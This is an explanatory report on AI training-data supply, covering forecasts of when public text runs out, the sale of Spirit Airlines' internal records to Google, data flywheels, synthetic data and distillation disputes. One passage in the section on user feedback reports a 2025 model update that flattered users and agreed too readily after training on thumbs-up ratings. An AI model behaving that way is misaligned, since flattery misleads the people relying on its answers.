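In early 2024 the largest training datasets contained about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published since 2010 and found that datasets had grown 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the time needed to reach 400 trillion tokens is

ln(400 / 10) / ln(2.4) ≈ 4.2 years

which gives 2028.

Past growth depended on developers buying more computing power each year, so the team made a second projection from computing itself. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An influential 2022 study found that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of computing by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

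tokens = √(20/6 × C)

where C is the number of operations. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use about 408 trillion tokens, and the team expected runs of that size around 2028. The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight and has an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

That interval is narrow even though the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten, because demand grows 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, demand grows tenfold in about 2.6 years, so a stock ten times larger would delay the date by only that long.

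Developers' choices also affect the date. Many overtrain their models, which means training a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Training with five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter takes about 2.2 times as much text for the same amount of computing, which would bring the date forward to 2027. Epoch AI calculated that overtraining by a factor of 100 would have used up the stock by 2025.

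### What developers have used since

The forecast can now be compared with what developers have disclosed. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) collects figures for downloadable models up to February 2026. Later figures come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
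| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | spring 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Nemotron-3 Nano (Nvidia) | December 2025 | 25 trillion |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | first half of 2026 | 33 trillion |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | mid-2026 | more than 35 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

Extrapolated from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024, the trend reaches 24 trillion a year later and 58 trillion by mid-2026. The largest datasets of spring 2025 were well above the trend, but disclosed sizes then stopped growing. The largest dataset among the 2026 models in the table, LongCat-2.0's, was about 40% below the trend and no larger than Llama 4 Scout's a year earlier.

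Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of how fast language datasets grow to 3.7 times a year, a rate at which they would reach 400 trillion tokens in under three years. The dataset sizes disclosed in 2026 are even further below that trend. The same table of datasets, which runs to August 2025, lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The figure for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day is only 23 trillion, so the larger one may well have been estimated from computing power.

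The totals also overstate how much human text developers used. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a 2026 model trained on 17 trillion tokens, and the data supplier had generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it. Counts aren't strictly comparable, since developers divide text into tokens differently. The same text that makes up Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion by the other methods its developers compared.

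The biggest gap in the evidence is that developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish token counts. Even some downloadable models lack this information. For example, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page lists the size of that model's text training data as "Undisclosed". A company could have trained on 100 trillion tokens without outsiders knowing.

Growth in computing power provides an indirect check on the forecast. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of that had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the dataset would have contained about 41 trillion tokens, close to the size of the largest disclosed datasets. The forecast's figure of 5 × 10²⁸ operations is a hundred times larger. At fivefold growth a year, training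 runs would reach it just under three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, so computing is still roughly on course for 2028.

Computing has therefore grown as fast as forecast, but disclosed datasets have not. Developers may be using more of their computing for larger models or post-training, or may have found that selecting data carefully works better than adding more of it. About 70% of the data for Motif 3 came from open datasets that Nvidia had already prepared. If disclosed datasets resumed growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from 40 trillion tokens in mid-2026, they would reach 400 trillion in early 2029, so 2028 now looks somewhat early for the developers who publish figures.

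### Three meanings of "running out"

People who say that AI is running out of text may mean that developers have used all of it, that they have used all the good text, or that more text no longer helps much. The evidence for each claim is different.

Developers have almost certainly not used all the text on the public web. Even if all 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout had been human-written web text, they would have made up about 8% of the median estimate of the stock, and less than a third of the estimate at the low end of the 95% interval.

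It is harder to say whether developers have used all the good text. Applying the 10–40% quality range to the median stock gives 51 to 204 trillion good tokens, so 40 trillion would be roughly a fifth to four-fifths of them. The lowest stock estimate gives only 13 to 52 trillion, in which case the largest developers might have used nearly all of them. All of these figures include pages whose owners now block AI crawlers.

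The shortage also varies by language. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one multilingual web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens each for languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Developers of models for those languages have always been short of text. Even in English, Ai2 repeated its best pages rather than use its weakest ones, which makes sense only if good text is scarcer than text in general.

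The claim that more text no longer helps much could be true even if the supply were unlimited. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Villalobos and colleagues use a rule in which the avoidable part shrinks in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is the amount of computing used in training, when developers increase model size and text together. Ten times as much computing is enough to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text, and it removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. The next tenfold increase removes about 29% of what remains. Equal improvements therefore take more and more computing, but the rule contains no point at which progress suddenly stops. The rule also covers only how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to how useful the model is.

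Villalobos and colleagues calculated that after using up the stock of public text, developers could keep improving their models for another three to six years, at a slowing rate, by training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. They also expected synthetic data and more efficient training methods to make up for much of the shortage.

### The "peak data" dispute

Two well-known figures in AI have said the shortage is already here. OpenMined quotes Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, as claiming in 2025 that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the world had reached "peak data".

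Musk's claim is wrong if taken literally, because the public web alone contains far more text than any developer is known to have used. Sutskever's phrase is easier to defend if it means that supply has levelled off while computing power has not. The forecast puts the web's growth at 10% a year at most, while computing power for the largest models grows by about 400% a year.

OpenMined replies that most data was never public. It estimates the data AI has not yet used at more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), and says this amount doubles every two years. If all of it were text, it would be roughly 90 million times the median public stock, but the total includes every kind of data, so it is of little use for estimating how much unused text there is.

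Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much private text exists. From the number of users and the average length of their posts, they estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. They scaled these up by each site's share of web traffic to get about 760 trillion tokens for all closed platforms, which they consider accurate only to within a factor of ten. Messaging apps might hold over 1,000 trillion more, and email perhaps another 625 trillion.

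OpenMined is therefore right that there is more private text than public text, but there is only a few times more, not millions of times more. Adding closed platforms and messages to the public stock would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand in the forecast grows so quickly. In practice the delay would probably be shorter, because using people's private messages would seriously breach their privacy, the average tweet is only about seven tokens long, and rival companies hold different parts of the supply. Paying people to write new text would not help much either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

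OpenMined has a stronger argument that does not depend on how much data there is. A model meant to improve health care needs clinical records, and one meant to help with laboratory science needs the untidy results of real experiments. The public web contains little of either, so this data could be worth buying even in amounts far too small to change the forecast of when public text runs out.

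## How a private dataset can improve a model and what buyers pay

A proprietary dataset is one that a single organisation holds and others cannot freely obtain. It can help a model developer in three main ways. It may contain knowledge that is missing from the web. It may show how people do a job from start to finish, which the developer can use to build practice tasks for agents. It may also record how users respond to a product, which helps the developer improve that product and perhaps win more users. A private dataset also adds to the developer's supply of text, but that benefit is tiny, even with an airline's entire archive.

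### How much text an airline's records add

Spirit Airlines, a low-cost US carrier, stopped flying in May 2026 and went through bankruptcy. In August, Google won an auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, made the losing bid of $7.5 million, according to Fortune (2026).

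PPC Land, a marketing news site, took these counts from the sale schedule:

| Type of record | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails, from 80,000 accounts since 2018 | 100 million |
| Microsoft Teams records, mostly chat messages | 500 million |
| Files on SharePoint and OneDrive | about 37.7 million |
| IT support tickets | 667,563 |
| Lines of code, in 516 repositories | about 30 million |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 372,585 |
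| Pull requests (proposed changes, with the discussion of each) | 43,170 |

The sale left out Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty-programme records, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

If an email averages 200 tokens and a chat message 30, the emails hold 20 billion tokens and the messages 15 billion. The total of 35 billion is 0.35% of a 10-trillion-token collection, which would itself be small by 2026 standards.

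The 2022 study behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, gives a way to estimate what the extra text is worth. They fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is the error that no model can avoid, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Only the last term, the data term, depends on D. Increasing D by 0.35% multiplies that term by 1.0035^−0.28, which lowers it by about 0.1%. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.09 out of a total loss of 1.8, so the total loss falls by about 0.005%. Epoch AI later refitted the same results and got an exponent closer to 0.37, which would lower the data term by 0.13% instead.

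The archive may be much bigger than the August schedule suggests. The SmarterArticles blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items. On the same assumptions, these would be 400 billion tokens, or 4% of the collection, and would lower the data term by about 1.1%. The larger count is plausible if it covers everything in the mailboxes, since 100 million emails would mean only about three a week for each account. But it probably includes thousands of copies of every company-wide announcement, and developers remove duplicates before training.

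Doubling a 10-trillion-token collection would take about 286 archives of the size in the August schedule. At Spirit's price, they would cost $2.9 billion and reduce the data term by less than 18%. Any worthwhile advantage must therefore come from what the records contain. The formula can't measure that, because it counts a token from an engineer's fault report the same as a token from any web page.

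### Knowledge that the web lacks

Training on private text can teach a model facts and vocabulary that rarely appear elsewhere. How long that knowledge stays useful depends on the subject. Spirit's old fares and crew rosters are of little use now that the airline has closed, but its maintenance records might still help a model learn how faults in a particular aircraft part usually develop.

The best-documented attempt to build a model around a company's own data is BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, had gathered financial documents for decades. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that slightly more than half of the roughly 700 billion training tokens came from this collection and the rest from public datasets. On five public tests of financial language, the model averaged 62.5, while three general models of the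 time, one of them more than three times its size, scored between 52 and 54. Its lead was far larger on Bloomberg's internal tests of whether a piece of news was good or bad for a company.

However, GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the Bloomberg paper. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions about the figures in company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also far better at judging the tone of financial news. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places.

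GPT-4, a general model trained without Bloomberg's archive, thus outperformed Bloomberg's specialist model on most of these tasks, probably because of its scale. Based on an estimate by Epoch AI, training GPT-4 took roughly 90 times as much computing as training Bloomberg's model. Some of the public tests may also have been in GPT-4's training data, which would exaggerate its lead.

BloombergGPT is weaker evidence for or against the value of exclusive data than it first appears. About 298 billion of the 363 billion tokens in the financial collection came from web pages Bloomberg selected for their financial content. Bloomberg's own news and analysis supplied only about 5 billion, less than 1% of the full training mix. The model's early lead over other models may therefore have come mainly from choosing the right public pages, which a competitor could also do. Bloomberg did not train a comparison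 model without its private documents, so nobody can tell how much they improved performance.

A private archive can still be valuable to a company that never trains a model from scratch. Bloomberg, for example, can give a general model the relevant documents when a customer asks a question. The customer benefits from both the archive and the better model, and the facts stay up to date.

### How work records become practice tasks

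Most of the recent demand for workplace records comes from developers who want agents that can do office work. They train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, which comes at the end of post-training. The agent attempts tasks, its attempts are graded, and the training makes the more successful actions more likely. This requires many realistic tasks, and an archive like Spirit's may contain enough material to create thousands of them.

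凤凰网's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade in failed companies' chat records, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The support ticket describes the problem, engineers discuss possible causes in the company's chat, an email explains the solution, and the code repository contains the fix. Each record alone would teach an agent little, but together they show how the team got from the complaint to the repair.

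To turn such a case into a practice task, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Rebuild the situation as it was before anyone fixed the fault, with simulated copies of the chat, mailbox and code.
2. Give the agent the original ticket and let it search, ask questions and edit the code.
3. Check whether the fault has gone, for instance by running tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired version.
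4. Repeat with many cases, so that the agent learns habits that work in general instead of one company's answers.

Surge AI, which prepares training data for several leading developers, builds environments of this kind and calls them "reinforcement-learning gyms". Nick Heiner, who leads the work, has argued that even the best models fail 40% of real workplace tasks, according to the description of The Neuron's podcast interview *Inside the Secret Labs Where AI Learns to Work* (March 2026). Surge profits if developers believe their agents need more practice, and newer models have come out since the interview.

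Even if only one Spirit support ticket in a hundred could become a task, Google would have more than 6,600 tasks. One pull request in ten would add another 4,300. By comparison, Ai2 used about 105,000 practice prompts for Olmo 3, but a task that takes an agent several hours can teach it more than a short mathematics problem. An archive's total size is a poor guide to how many such tasks it could provide. Heiner told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chat, email and calendars combined if the conversations are varied and detailed, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

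The method works best for software because tests can check the result. Many other tasks have no such check. If an agent drafts a reply to an angry supplier, the email an employee sent is only one possible answer, and it may not have been a good one. The records may also lack important steps that people settled by phone or in person. For buyers who specialise in failed companies, some of the recorded decisions presumably contributed to the failure. This matters more for tasks about strategy and pricing than for routine support, since an engineer at a badly run airline can still fix a login page competently.

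Tasks can be faulty even when they come from real work and have automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, consists of real bug reports from public software projects, with tests based on the fixes. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation by a Chinese business news site, reports that a check of 138 of the benchmark's tasks had found serious problems in 59.4%. OpenAI had chosen tasks for the check that models often failed, so the share in the full benchmark is probably lower. But an agent that trains on faulty tasks will sometimes receive no reward for a correct fix. Private archives have also had far less outside scrutiny than a famous benchmark.

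### Who sells workplace records and for how much

Before 2025 there was hardly any market for a failed start-up's chat messages, but several kinds of company now take part in one. SimpleClosure, which helps founders shut down their companies, added a service called Asset Hub in April 2026 for selling what is left. Its competitor Sunset does the same. Protege helps businesses work out whether they can sell their internal data and arranges the deals. Mercor, Surge AI and Turing buy records and use them to produce training material for AI developers. Some developers also buy directly, as Google did from Spirit. SpaceX, which now owns the company behind Grok, has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train that model, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

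Most reported deals are for modest sums. A closing company usually gets $10,000 to $100,000, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which cites Forbes. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto start-up in 2026, told MIT Technology Review that its code brought in around $25,000. The captioning company cielo24 got much more for 13 years of work records, according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Mercor approached the software start-up Warmly eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, a larger software company. Warmly's founder turned down Mercor's offer and several similar ones.

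| Company | Records | Price or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Miskell's start-up | Code | about $25,000 |
| The same start-up | Files, designs and chat | probably about $15,000 |
| cielo24 | 13 years of work records | "hundreds of thousands of dollars" |
| Warmly | Chat, code, files and meeting transcripts | up to $300,000, refused |
| Spirit Airlines | Email, chat, files, code and operating records | $10 million |

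Google's price comes to about 1.7 cents per email or message on the August count, even if the rest of the archive is assigned no value. Chinese buyers pay far more for records that are already in the right form. People in the industry told Huxiu that a single record of a user's path through an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $140 to $420. A work task recorded with every step the person took can sell for around 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400, which would buy more than 80,000 messages at Spirit's average price. Sellers may accept less than these quoted prices, but the gap suggests that buyers value complete sequences of work much more than the number of words. A buyer of raw email must still find the useful cases, remove personal details and build the tasks.

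The best figures for the size of the market come from companies that profit from its growth. SimpleClosure had completed more than 150 data deals by October 2026 and expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year. Its chief executive reported that 47% of its shutdown deals included code or data. Protege said it had done at least $100 million of business in 2026 by August, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Those totals could well be accurate, but the sellers' explanations for the demand are more doubtful. Protege's chief executive, Bobby Samuels, told reporters that AI laboratories had more or less finished scraping the internet, which is hard to reconcile with estimates of how much public text exists. SimpleClosure tells founders that their data is worth most while the company is still operating, which may be true but also encourages them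 to become customers sooner.

### Whether buyers get exclusive data

Competitors may be able to buy the same private data that a company has paid for. In June 2026, Google invited some Android developers to sell it the code of their apps. Google promised that the arrangement was non-exclusive, according to SmarterArticles, so those developers can sell the same code to its rivals. This may suit Google if it only wants a better model, but it doesn't give Google a lasting lead.

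Intermediaries also have a reason to sell to as many developers as possible. Surge AI works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If it builds a practice environment from one company's chat history and sells it to all four, all their agents may improve without any gaining an advantage. Developers can pay extra for exclusivity, and Huxiu reports that some have bought datasets outright to keep them from competitors. Theft can end that exclusivity despite a contract. Huxiu also reports that Mercor lost 4 terabytes of data in a breach and that Meta then suspended its work with the company.

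The Spirit archive offers a better chance of exclusive use, since Google must keep the records confidential. But the auction covered only one airline's records, so a competitor that wants to teach an agent how large companies handle support tickets can try to buy another company's.

### The dispute over Spirit's staff records

The Association of Flight Attendants (AFA-CWA), the union for Spirit's cabin crew, discovered the planned auction in the bankruptcy papers. The union's complaint delayed approval of the sale until at least September, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. The union mainly argued that Spirit had excluded its customers' profiles from the sale but not its employees' messages and personnel records. In a filing quoted by Fortune, it called the employee data "far more confidential than the customer data" and complained that this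 data had much less protection.

Spirit's banker had told the court that the data would contain nothing that identified individuals, and Google had agreed not to try to identify anyone. In October, 121 members of Congress asked both companies in a letter to stop the sale. *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026) reports their concern that removing names and email addresses does not make such records anonymous. Spirit's personnel files included contracts, timecards, payroll and tax information.

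In November, Google accepted stricter terms that exclude medical records, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary files, and identity documents. A contractor must remove identifying details from the rest and assess the risk that someone could still recognise an employee or passenger. An independent reviewer, whom the union helps to choose, must examine that assessment before the contractor can certify the data. The union then dropped its objection, on condition that the court's order kept these protections.

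Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The approval allowed Google to take possession of the data, but by early December there was no public report that the sale had closed or that any data had changed hands. When an employer may sell its staff's records is a broader question of privacy and employment law.

The privacy terms may also affect how useful the archive is. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* explains that the contractor's process should preserve links between the remaining records. If the contractor replaces an engineer's name with the same code everywhere, an agent can still follow that person from the ticket to the chat to the repair, whereas deleting the name may make it impossible to tell who answered whom. Consistent codes make better practice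 tasks, but they also link everything one person wrote, which makes that person easier to identify. The excluded files probably matter less to Google, since few agents need to learn from drug test results.

### How users improve a product

A company with a popular product receives new data every day without buying it. The company can use that data to improve the product, which can attract more users and bring in more data. Supporters often call this loop a data flywheel. It works only if the data improves the product noticeably, the improvement attracts users, and competitors cannot reach the same quality with less data.

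Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published an unusually clear example of the first step. Its Tab model watches a programmer type and suggests the next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explained how it trained the model on these choices. An accepted suggestion might earn a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one −0.25, while making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

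0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns not to make suggestions that are less likely than that to help. The method needs feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version, collected users' responses for up to two hours, trained on them and released the next version.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them, so the number accepted barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. The product became less distracting, which programmers probably appreciated, but the figures do not show that it helped them with more of their work or attracted new users. The figures also come from Cursor, which sells the product.

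A smaller competitor could use the same method, but more slowly. Cursor's Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. A product with a tenth of the traffic would need about 20 hours to collect that many. This delay would put the competitor at a disadvantage, especially if Cursor could keep improving at the same rate.

Feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this had probably weakened other training against flattery. A large collection of ratings is most useful where users can judge the answer well. Programmers who accept a bad edit usually find out when their code fails, but people may give bad personal advice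 a thumbs-up and never learn that it was wrong.

### What economists have found about returns to data

Economists have studied whether more data keeps improving a product, mostly in online shopping and search. The effect depends on which kind of data grows. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined Amazon's forecasts of product demand. Forecasts became more accurate as Amazon gained more weeks of sales history for a product, though each extra week helped less than the one before. Data on more products in the same category made little difference.

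Studies of search engines offer mixed evidence on whether more data improves results. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied changes in how long search engines kept users' past searches and found little evidence that keeping less history made results less accurate. Schaefer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in Learning from Data*, studied Yahoo's search records and found that results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had more data on the individual users. These findings could both be true if recent searches are useful and old ones mostly repeat information the engine already has.

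*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, used Microsoft's search records to estimate that giving its Bing search engine access to Google's data on queries and clicks would improve Bing's results only slightly. Their experiment with users suggested that habit, default settings and mistaken beliefs about Bing's quality explained much more of Google's lead. If chatbots are similar, a company could stay ahead because people are used to its product, even when its data gives it little advantage.

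*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), by the economists Hagiu and Wright, distinguishes learning from many users, which can improve the product for everyone, from learning about one user, which improves it for that person. A chatbot that remembers a customer's projects and preferences does the second kind of learning. The customer would lose that memory by switching, which helps the company keep existing users but does nothing to attract new ones. Both kinds of learning can also reach a limit. Hagiu and Wright had earlier given the example of smart thermostats, which learn a household's preferred temperatures in a few days. More data then adds little, and a rival's thermostat can catch up within a week.

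Casado and Lauten of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also made the sceptical case in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019). They argued that useful new data usually becomes more expensive to collect as a company grows, while each addition is worth less. Their firm invests both in companies that compete with large data holders and in companies that sell data-based products, so it has interests on both sides.

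A study of a single dataset may underestimate the advantage of a company that has many. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that the largest technology firms gain power by combining data from several markets and stages of AI development. For example, Google could train an agent on Spirit's tickets, offer the agent to businesses that already use Google's email and documents, and learn from their employees' corrections. A company without those customers could not copy this process by buying similar records. The argument is plausible, but it still needs evidence that combining the data improves the agent. Radsch also works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration.

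None of the studies of shopping and search involved large language models, which can apply what they learn from one task to others. A model trained on airline support tickets might learn skills that help with hospital support tickets, which would raise the value of each archive. It would also make archives easier to replace, because a model could learn the same skills from many different companies' records.

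### The missing comparison

MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Developers appear to run such tests privately. Huxiu found that Chinese model makers now train with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helps, and have stopped buying from suppliers whose data was disorganised. At least some purchases have therefore disappointed buyers, but nobody outside these companies knows how many or by how much.

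A useful public experiment would train three copies of one model, the first on tasks from real company records, the second on tasks written by hired experts, and the third on tasks from another model. Each copy would get the same amount of computing, and the developers would report what each set of tasks cost. The final test would have to use work from a company that contributed no training data, because a model that has learned only Spirit's procedures would be of little use to anyone else.

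Developers have an obvious reason to keep good results secret, but data sellers could attract customers by publishing a convincing one. Surge AI has both the practice environments needed for an experiment and enough revenue ($1.2 billion, according to The Neuron) to pay for it. No seller has published such an experiment, which is a slight reason for doubt, although their contracts with developers may forbid it.

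The price of the Spirit archive is not good evidence that it improves models. Two companies were willing to pay at least $7.5 million, but Mercor may have based its bid on what it expected AI developers to pay, and both companies could have relied on the same untested belief. Google also did not need to be confident that the records would help, since a 5% chance of an improvement worth $200 million would justify paying up to $10 million.

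## How rivals make up for data they do not own

Google agreed to pay $10 million for one airline's records, but a competitor can build an agent with the same skills without them. It can generate training data with a model, train on the answers of a rival's model, use text that anyone may copy, or pay for similar data from someone else.

### Synthetic data

Developers produce much of their synthetic pretraining data by rewriting existing text. A developer gives a model a web page and asks it to restate the page as, for example, an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The rewritten version keeps the facts but changes the wording and removes clutter. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, measured the benefit in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. An early version of the model answered 23.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after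 ten passes over the same text, compared with 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewritings.

Training a model on rewritten versions of a text teaches it more than repeating the original, but rewriting doesn't add facts. A rival can't learn how faults developed in Spirit's aircraft by rewriting web pages, however many it rewrites.

Developers can also generate new problems if they can check the answers. Google DeepMind did this for AlphaGeometry, a system it described in Nature in January 2024. A program drew random geometric figures, worked out statements that followed from each, and traced every statement back to the steps needed to prove it. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, without human examples. The trained system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with ten for the best earlier program.

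Few subjects allow such complete checking. More often, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer keeps the attempts that reach a known answer or pass a set of tests. This selection can make the dataset better than the model that produced it. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and the checker accepts every correct solution and 2% of the wrong ones. Only 1.3% of the accepted solutions will be wrong, compared with 40% before checking. If the model solves only 5% of the problems, more than a quarter of the solutions accepted by the same checker will be wrong. A small weakness in the checker therefore matters most on hard problems, where new training data would be most useful. Many office tasks have no reliable checker, and a second model used as a judge may miss the same errors as the first.

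### Model collapse and mixtures with human text

The best-known warning against synthetic data is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, and trained a fresh copy only on that dataset. They repeated this for several generations, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was small when they kept a random tenth of the original articles in each generation's training data.

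Rare material disappears first. For example, if a simple model only counts words, and a word makes up one in every thousand, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the word is missing, the next model trained on that sample gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They pointed out that developers usually add synthetic text to the human text they already have. In a simple statistical model, they compared the error that sampling noise causes under the two practices. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times what it was after one. If the data accumulates, the error is multiplied by

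1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is ten times as large with replacement but only 1.55 times as large with accumulation. Their experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

Accumulation also gives each new model more training data, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. In a follow-up, Kazdan and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and drew it at random from the growing pool. The models got worse slowly instead of collapsing. Human text therefore has to remain a reasonable share of the training data, but a developer with a good collection has little reason to fear the sudden failure described in the Nature paper.

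*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of mixing synthetic text with web text, with more than 1,000 models trained. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text, and training only on model-written textbooks was worse in many subjects. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better rewritings, so a small company can afford this method.

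Some developers now use a larger share of synthetic text. Nearly half of the training text for Arcee AI's Trinity Large may have been synthetic. Arcee's supplier, DatologyAI, had reported in 2025 that its synthetic data made training up to 7.7 times faster than ordinary web data, though it sells such data. Trinity shows that a large share can work, but Arcee did not publish a comparison model trained on less synthetic text, so it is unclear whether a smaller share would have worked better.

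### Distillation

A company that sells access to a model also lets competitors collect examples of what the model can do. Suppose Google trains an agent on Spirit's support tickets and sells it to businesses. A competitor could write thousands of similar tickets, collect the agent's solutions and train its own model to imitate them. The competitor's model would gain some of the skill that Google's agent learned from Spirit's tickets, even though the competitor never saw them. Google could not fully prevent this while selling the agent, because an answer that is useful to a customer is also useful for training.

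In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work by using its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's written reasoning. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same Alibaba model solved only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it through direct practice on problems with checkable answers.

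The copying model learns mainly what its developer thinks to ask about. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks the examples did not cover. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, similarly explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026) that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of development but cannot copy a whole model.

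In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had been systematically collecting the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

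On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency also accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

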